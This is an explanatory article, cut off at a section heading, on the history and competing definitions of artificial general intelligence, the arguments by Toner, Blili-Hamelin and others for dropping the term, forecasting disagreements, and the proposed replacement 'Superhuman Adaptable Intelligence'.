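# Replacing the term AGI: proposed new names for highly capable AI, and whether renaming hides a lack of progress

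## What does "AGI" mean, and where did the name come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with broad ability, at roughly the human level or above. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. For about two decades AGI has been the distant goal of one part of the AI field, and more recently it has become the declared aim of several large companies. Since 2025 a number of researchers and company leaders have argued for dropping the name, and some have proposed others. Sceptics reply that a new name is convenient for companies that promised general AI and have not delivered it. Whether they are right depends largely on what people promised under the old name, which varied.

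### Why "AI" was no longer enough

The people who founded the field in the 1950s already used "artificial intelligence" to mean an ambitious goal, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes as machines with intelligence comparable to that of humans. Researchers mostly built narrow AI instead, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The best-known example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses their match to show what narrow AI lacked. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

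The term "AI" had come to cover both narrow systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and machines with general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of "AGI" to researchers who disliked the field's narrowing and wanted "to get back to that original goal" of general intelligence. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on games. She points out that some of that narrow work later helped advance machine intelligence.

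### From a security paper to a company charter

The earliest known use of the term comes from outside this debate. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was worried about arms races, and in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) he considered what would happen if armies and weapons factories could run without people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take part in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared about whether a machine could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious or modelled on the brain.

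Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

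The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but the editors saw two problems with it. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. And philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel did not love "AGI" either. He concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

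For some years the term was used mainly by a small community, which has held an annual conference under that name since 2008. Its members had been outsiders. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that if you talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". Business leaders then took the term over, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made AGI its mission. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The definition of AGI now had practical consequences. The company's emphasis has since shifted. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) summed up the principles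 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 as less about AGI and more about power.

### Definitions that still compete

Gubrud's definition is about doing: can the machine take over the job? Legg and Hutter wanted something that would apply to any agent at all, human, animal or machine. They condensed dozens of existing definitions into one phrase, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

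Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment is any situation that a computer could in principle simulate and that gives rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The agent's "universal intelligence", Υ, is the weighted total of its expected rewards across all environments.

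Deep Blue, for example, earns a very high V at chess and little anywhere else. Its total is tiny because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. The formula expresses generality neatly in mathematics, but its main drawback as a test is that nobody can compute K exactly. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, raises the more basic objection that program length depends on the reference computer the program is written for, and a suitable choice of that computer can make any software agent score as optimal. The formula also ranks agents from less to more intelligent without setting a point at which "AGI" begins.

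François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither has seen, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Bennett traces this definition back to Legg and Hutter's, and the mathematics is related, but Chollet rejects their all-purpose scale. He calls the pursuit of general intelligence in an absolute sense "conceptually unsound" and would measure machines against the range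 of tasks that people face.

Chollet also built a test, the ARC series of puzzles. The paper for its third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system needs in an unfamiliar game-like environment with the number people need. To beat the test, a system must match or exceed human efficiency, averaged over environments its developers have not seen. Puzzles of this kind may not represent learning in general. The computer scientist Ben Recht calls ARC "so specific and weird" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

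OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by what it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Businesses and governments care about such work, and "most" leaves room for failures, but the definition excludes whatever people do not get paid for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Other definitions use economic results instead of abilities. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions that set the bar at $100 billion in profits or at 10% growth in the world economy.

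Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has kept closer to the older ambition. Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) quotes him describing a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Read literally, this is very demanding, since no one person can do everything that humans can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require less, only the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. They test an AI on ten broad abilities adapted from human psychology, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and average the results into a score, with 100% meaning AGI.

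| Definition | Doing or learning | Which tasks | Level compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Doing, with general knowledge | Industrial and military work | Match or exceed |
| Legg and Hutter | Collecting reward, including by learning | All computable environments | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Doing | Most economically valuable work | Exceed |
| Chollet | Learning | New tasks within the human range | Match |
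| Hassabis | Doing | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Match |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly doing | Ten broad cognitive abilities | Match one educated adult |

The distinction between current performance and the ability to learn is older than AI. Legg and Hutter illustrate it by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly and adapts to new situations, but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid. The answer depends on whether intelligence is measured by current performance, which favours the adult, or by learning, which may well favour the child.

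The range of tasks AGI is expected to do has also shrunk over time. Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Robotics lagged, and according to Science News, most of the field moved to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to only the economically valuable ones. A company can therefore announce AGI under the latest definition without a machine that does the physical work Minsky predicted.

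### General is not the same as good

Much of the confusion comes from running together how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Musser gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, could barely put a coherent passage together, yet people could ask them for almost anything. They were general and weak. (Some researchers have built graded scales that score breadth and performance separately.)

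Superintelligence, or ASI, usually means AI far more capable than humans in most or all fields, though some companies now use the word more loosely. The early AGI researchers expected their machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point". Gubrud thought the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be short, if it existed at all. He reasoned that a machine with human intelligence would not tire, could draw directly on fast processors and databases, and could be copied without needing twenty years of schooling, so "merely to reproduce human intelligence" would probably be to surpass human capability.

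According to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. By contrast, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, a system that is general already counts as AGI, and later advances only improve it. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. This is Chollet's test in plainer words. Bach and Agüera y Arcas both describe the machines accurately but disagree about what the "general" in AGI has to include.

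### Jagged systems and the trouble they cause

A definition with a threshold works best when abilities rise together. They roughly do in people, who tend to do well on one kind of mental test if they do well on another, but they often don't in AI. Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues found this pattern in the systems they tested in 2025, which were narrower than educated humans overall but far ahead of them on some tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) replaces the single score with a profile across ten mental faculties, each compared with a sample of people. One of its hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten, and another has a serious weakness in at least one.

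Suppose a company builds an AI that handles accounts, contracts, software and market research better than most professionals, and works for weeks without supervision. It has no lasting memory, so by the next day it has lost whatever it learned unless somebody wrote it into its instructions. It eventually wins an unfamiliar puzzle game, but takes ten times as many moves as a person would.

This system is plausibly AGI under OpenAI's charter, provided that office work of this sort, rather than work such as nursing or plumbing, makes up most of what is economically valuable. It clearly fails the standard of *ARC-AGI-3*. It also falls short of Hassabis's description, since people can easily remember last week and it can't. If it scored full marks on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test and zero on storing long-term memories, its average would be 90%, which is not AGI but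 looks close. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this averaging because outstanding results in one area can hide the complete absence of another. Agüera y Arcas would say that AGI arrived several generations of software ago.

These verdicts depend on the definition of AGI, not on any disputed fact about the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions in this way and finds that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The company usually chooses the definition, and that choice can therefore decide whether it has kept its promise.

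### The word, the concept and the goal

"Replacing AGI" can mean replacing any of three things, and an argument for replacing one may not support replacing the others.

The term AGI involves three things that can change separately: the label, the concept it refers to, and the goal that researchers and companies are pursuing. Goertzel and Pennachin changed only the label when they renamed their book from "Real AI" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The concept changed under the same label when greasing cars and making coffee dropped out of most definitions of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the goal with several specific ones. They argue that the shared term gives an "illusion of consensus", and they count eight different notions of generality in use in machine learning, from the variety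 of tasks a system performs to whether it has seen similar tasks in training. Renaming the single goal would not address their complaint. Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal but keeps the label "AGI" in the name of his test.

A change of word is the easiest of these to see and, by itself, the least important. It becomes important when the concept or goal changes too and nobody says so, because people who remember the old promise then cannot tell whether it was kept, postponed or abandoned.

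The strong version of the suspicion about the new names is that companies and researchers are renaming AGI because progress in AI has stalled. The weak version is that AI is improving, but the renaming hides that it still lacks abilities promised under the name AGI.

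## Why do some researchers want to stop using the term?

Researchers who want to drop the term "AGI" have two main complaints: the term has become too vague to use, and AGI is a poor goal for research however it is defined. Neither complaint depends on AI having stalled. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term stopped being useful because AI improved.

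### When vagueness starts to matter

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than one specific point. She does not regard this as a fault in itself. People talk usefully about love and justice without agreeing on definitions, and a vague word is useful as long as listeners understand roughly what it means. "AGI" was clear enough in the early 2000s, when AI systems could recognise postcodes or detect credit card fraud but were so far from meeting any definition of AGI that nobody needed to say which one they meant.

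The best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system may meet one definition years before it meets the next. Toner imagines three people discussing AGI who may all believe they are talking about the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, equipped with tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like the human brain, consciousness included.

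Toner doubts the still common expectation that people will know AGI when they see it, because "serious people" announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor guess that the two camps have different kinds of work in mind. A general ability may turn into a useful product quickly in one field and slowly in another, so people who picture different fields disagree about how far off AGI is.

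Later announcements have been no clearer. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Naming a test might not have settled the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, the series of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Astra's score therefore depends on whether the system is defined to include the adapter.

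Whether people have an ability also depends on the surroundings and help they are assumed to have. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post that takes up Toner's essay, asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. But one could also say the Stone Age, since people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since no single person shut in a room with a notepad could produce a working plan. Most definitions of AGI don't specify these conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets.

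In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, made a comparison similar to Toner's, likening the term to "the Bay Area", the region around San Francisco, as a driving destination. The name is specific enough for a driver setting out from the other side of the country. Near the end of the trip, it is too vague for choosing an exit, because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose lie along different roads.

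The image fits Toner's account of how the term lost its usefulness, but it does not obviously support her conclusion. A driver who has to choose an exit needs a specific address, not a new name for the Bay Area. Seen this way, the term was always vague, and people notice now because they are getting close to something real.

How far the comparison holds depends partly on distances. Bay Area cities are about an hour apart, so a wrong exit costs little. If AI will meet different definitions of AGI decades apart, a government or a business that prepares for the wrong one could lose a great deal. It also depends on there being a region to drive to. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, denies that there is. As 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) reports, Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance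 that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off, and says it "does not refer to anything real". The blog's answer is in its title. If Vallor is right, a more precise address would not help. (A related argument, that even human intelligence is not truly general, underlies the replacement term in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).)

The term AGI has defenders, and some of its critics keep using it. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, complains that everyone now says AGI is poorly specified and "then proceeds to talk about AGI timelines". These people may simply be inconsistent, or they may need a word for the large change they expect and have not found a better one. Toner herself would keep "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AI will soon be very good and very important, because she finds its vagueness useful.

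In place of "AGI", Toner mostly recommends naming specific milestones, but for people who want a single word for AI far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence". She admits that this word is just as fuzzy and works only because such AI is still far away. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* disputes that it works, arguing that "superintelligence" has also become too vague and that it may not be far off in fields where a computer can check the answers. Toner's argument implies that any such word will become less useful as AI approaches what it describes, and that this will happen sooner if progress is faster.

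### How much disagreement comes from definitions?

The term's vagueness is a problem in forecasting, because a forecaster has to predict a date for something specific. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research institute, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They conclude that unclear definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about dates.

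Some forecasters disagree only because they are predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software instantly.

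Other forecasters define AGI differently. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047. Metaculus needs questions that can eventually be settled, which tends to make its definition of AGI narrower and easier to meet. But its forecasters are also different people, and they answered more than two years after the survey, so the 14-year gap can't be attributed to definitions alone.

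In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and, separately, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a difference of 69 years.

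Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation of labour requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. The questionnaire does not support this, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. They do not know what caused the gap. It may be an effect of the wording or of the earlier questions. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

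The 69 years therefore do not measure the cost of disagreeing about what AGI is. If anything they are bad news for people who think that a written definition solves the problem, since two definitions that come to nearly the same thing produced dates a lifetime apart. Even with the definition held fixed, the form of the question mattered. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Among those who instead gave probabilities for set years, the 50% point was 34 years away. (The survey is now three years old, and is better evidence about wording than about dates.)

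Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks definitions fail in this way because they rely on "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". She wrote in January 2026 that such phrases make people's eyes glaze over and that different people read them in very different ways. She tries to avoid "AGI", which in her view "practically begs to be watered down", and prefers to forecast concrete outcomes. One is a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and bets that many people who say AGI is already here would find her view "absolutely crazy". She seems more cautious than they are because she says AGI has not arrived, but she probably expects more from AI over the next decade than they do.

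Researchers would still disagree a good deal even if every term were perfectly defined. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They regard the central dispute as whether existing designs will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether researchers still need fundamentally new ideas. Better wording can make that dispute easier to see but cannot resolve it. In a forecasting tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.

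The confusion can affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames held in 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises show that people bring their own definitions, but do not separate the effect of those definitions from the effect of the expected date.

### Six objections to AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with what researchers choose to work on than with whether people understand one another. They object to treating AGI as a "north-star goal", a single aim that guides the whole field. They think this worsens six "traps", their term for existing obstacles to choosing good goals.

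The "illusion of consensus" arises when a familiar word makes people assume they share a goal, so they never argue about which goals are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the researcher Christopher Summerfield as saying that AI researchers hope to build AGI although "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like." Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think contested words are always harmful. Researchers know that "fairness" has mathematical definitions that contradict each other, so arguing about it brings out the values behind each definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the argument about "AGI" mostly stays hidden.

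A vague goal also makes weak evidence look strong, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". If nobody defines failure in advance, researchers can present almost any result as a step towards the goal. One study found that a model could link specific objects with a more general visual context, and offered this as evidence of "imagination". The word suggests a human faculty, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that using it this way skips the question of whether the model has anything like that faculty.

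"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of a goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value. Calling somebody intelligent, like calling them healthy, is partly a way of approving of their condition. Legg and Hutter's definition of "universal intelligence" is the example. Their formula gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, which is mathematically tidy but determines which abilities count most without anybody asking which abilities people need.

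In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or money instead of merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count OpenAI's definition as an example, because "economically valuable work" reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. They also include the race for top scores on popular tests, which earns researchers money and reputation even when the scores predict little about real use. They are wary of Chollet's ARC puzzles for the same reason. The field has been misled by fashion before, when most researchers neglected for decades the neural networks on which modern AI depends, while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand.

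"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by cutting corners now. Researchers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, but this becomes a problem when somebody has to test it. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system that its makers advertise as able to act "in any environment" has no such conditions.

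The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is about who takes part. News reports repeat claims that AI can replace experts in a field without asking those experts, and the cost of computing leaves a few large companies to set the direction of AI. As an example of how exclusion affects products, the paper cites image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported the fault in 2015, and it was still occurring more than eight years later.

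One weakness in the argument is that some of these problems can arise without AGI as a goal. The image-recognition software in the last example is narrow AI, and its makers could exclude people without aiming at AGI. The race for test scores and the loose experimental methods are also common throughout machine learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes such problems worse, which is plausible but harder to demonstrate than the problems themselves. The connection is strongest for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, where the vagueness of "general" directly causes the problem.

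To avoid these traps, they recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific language, so that outsiders do not misunderstand what a system achieves. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing resources more evenly instead of putting most of them into AGI. Finally, they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, the workers who label training data, and researchers from other disciplines.

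One reply is that AGI is a good goal that needs a better definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, proposed levels of AGI modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and concede that such efforts might avoid the traps. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives the reply some further support. It finds that definitions from research, unlike those from companies, repeatedly emphasise adaptation, learning and the transfer of skills to new situations. These definitions "do not remove ambiguity", but they narrow the range of meanings.

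Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons against keeping AGI as a goal. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the word has gathered so many utopian and dystopian associations that even a careful definition will not stop interested parties from using it to ask for money and power. Third, a grand technical goal draws attention away from whether technology helps people. If the field must have an overarching aim, they would prefer that it be helping people.

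The case for a shared goal is stronger than this argument allows. A common word helps scattered people find each other and pool their work, as "AGI" did for the outsiders who began holding conferences under that name in 2008. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong consensus may be crucial for some problems, such as climate change, and object only to assuming from the start that AI research needs it. Their own substitute, "supporting and benefiting human beings", has the same fault they find in AGI, since it is at least as vague and people disagree about it at least as much.

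### New name or stated definition?

Writers could avoid much of the confusion by saying which definition of AGI they are using, without giving up the term. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces disputes over whether AGI is here, near or even possible to people using different definitions "without marking the difference". In their review, Sarma and colleagues say that by AGI they mainly mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they flag forecasts that use another meaning. Brockman could have defined the term in a sentence. The survey results suggest that such a sentence works best with a concrete example of what the system would have to do.

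A definition is less useful when people disagree about what deserves admiration. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, found in politics, art and morality. Such words both describe and praise, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about them whatever the evidence. "Intelligence" is clearly one of these words, so another test result will not persuade someone who values quick learning to accept a definition based on finished work. A new name that kept the word "intelligence" would probably lead to the same disagreement.

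Changing the name is most useful when readers remember the old term's associations rather than its stated definition. If a laboratory announces "AGI, by which we mean software that does most office work", many readers will remember "AGI" and picture a mind that can do everything. In such cases, the term's cultural baggage is a reason to replace it, at least until the new term acquires baggage of its own.

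Neither a definition nor a new name would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the many definitions "a symptom, not the disease". People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on the world. A definition that developers can check in advance has to describe the system itself, but the system's effects depend heavily on how people adopt it. They contrast this with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and had immediate consequences. OpenAI's charter tries to define AGI by its effects on work, but no laboratory can test for those. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Tests of behaviour are easier to run, but developers can also pass them more easily without building anything useful.

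Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that AGI will not be a milestone depends on AI taking decades to spread through the economy. Forecasters who expect very capable systems to help with their own adoption reject that timeline, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI able to improve itself without limit could bring sudden changes. Still, their objection applies equally to any new term that names a single threshold, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection applies to any term that names a single goal.

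Whoever chooses the term also gains some control. Fletcher and Khan argue that a company's definition of AGI affects what outsiders measure, what the company works on first and which problems it can postpone. A company that introduces a new term gets to make those choices again, so it should give the public a definition at least as clear as the old one and say which of its earlier promises still stand.

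## What do researchers propose instead?

The most detailed proposal for a new name is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv put forward in February 2026. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defines SAI as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do tasks humans can't. They want to change the goal of AI research as well as the term. Other researchers would rather list the specific events they expect, or keep "AGI" and divide it into grades.

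### Are people general?

SAI starts from the claim that human intelligence is not general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people who call it general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, handle objects and think abstractly, or that people can train for any field, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do, which makes humans general by definition.

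The first evidence Goldfeder and colleagues give is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with what people find easiest, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. They explain this by evolution. Our ancestors had to move around to survive but never had to play chess, so walking feels simple to us even though it is a very hard problem.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. They ask, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" and answer that he is not, compared with the best computers. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. Carlsen is good only by human standards, and humans as a species are bad at chess. Some animals also have abilities that people lack, such as navigating by echoes.

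The example shows that human performance is a poor upper limit for machines, but it is weaker evidence that people lack generality. Human brains didn't evolve for chess, yet Carlsen learned it, and other people wrote the programs that beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans adapt impressively, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", and it is hard to see how that range includes algebra or flying an aircraft.

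LeCun had already made this argument in public. In December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis and Musk make a weaker claim about the brain, that it is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They compare it to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

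Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. If it is, people still have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Hassabis describes what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it does in one lifetime. The limits matter more to someone building a machine. But if having such limits means something isn't general, no physical object could be general, and the word would be useless. We call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every illness. Hassabis can reasonably use "general" in the same relative way, provided he says which tasks he means.

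### Sorting the old definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that can already do important human work, while Chollet defines it as AI that can learn what humans can learn. SAI must be able to learn any important task, whether or not humans can do it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave out consciousness because they know of no test for it that engineers could use.

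They then set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning a system could meet it in theory. It must be consistent, so that a definition claiming generality describes something that is general. It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They apply these criteria to seven quoted definitions and give the main failure of each.

Four of the seven fail on consistency. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, and adults are not general. Hassabis's definition covers only what humans can do, and only cognitive tasks. Chollet himself concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The fourth is OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", which is plainly a subset of all work. That sentence appears twice in their table. It fails once as inconsistent, under the name of a DeepMind paper that had merely quoted it, and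 once under OpenAI's own name as impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. (Goldfeder and colleagues do say that a definition can fail in more than one way.)

A charge of inconsistency is an objection to the label, so dropping the word "general" would answer it. OpenAI's definition doesn't contain that word anyway. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply, and argue that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general will try to imitate humans, which is too modest an aim. That is a fair warning about definitions that stop at human level, but it has little force against OpenAI's, which describes machines that outperform people.

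### The "No Free Lunch" argument

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the remaining two definitions as infeasible, based on one of the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. Averaged over every possible problem, no optimisation method does better than any other. A method that assumes patterns will continue does well on problems where they continue and badly where they break, and across all possible problems these differences cancel out.

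Goldfeder and colleagues also make the argument in terms of energy. A system with 1,000 units of energy for learning can give 100 units to each of ten tasks, but only a thousandth of a unit to each of a million. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero. They conclude that no finite system could be good at everything computable, which rules out Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a goal.

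The theorem supports a weaker claim than this. It gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of them are patternless noise that nobody would want to solve. Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight, so a method that exploits simple patterns can score well on their scale. They also set no pass mark, so their scale can't be infeasible in the way a goal can.

The energy argument depends on the assumption that learning one task never helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks together can improve results when the tasks share a structure, although it can also make them worse. They also accept that one system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some large models already do. With that concession, their slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the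 AI that folds laundry becomes mostly advice about how to organise a system internally.

Their best evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. There is also evidence for breadth. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, according to results compiled by AGI Society. Specialists may still beat it in particular fields, but one system can now be very good at tasks with little in common.

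### Does SAI pass its own criteria?

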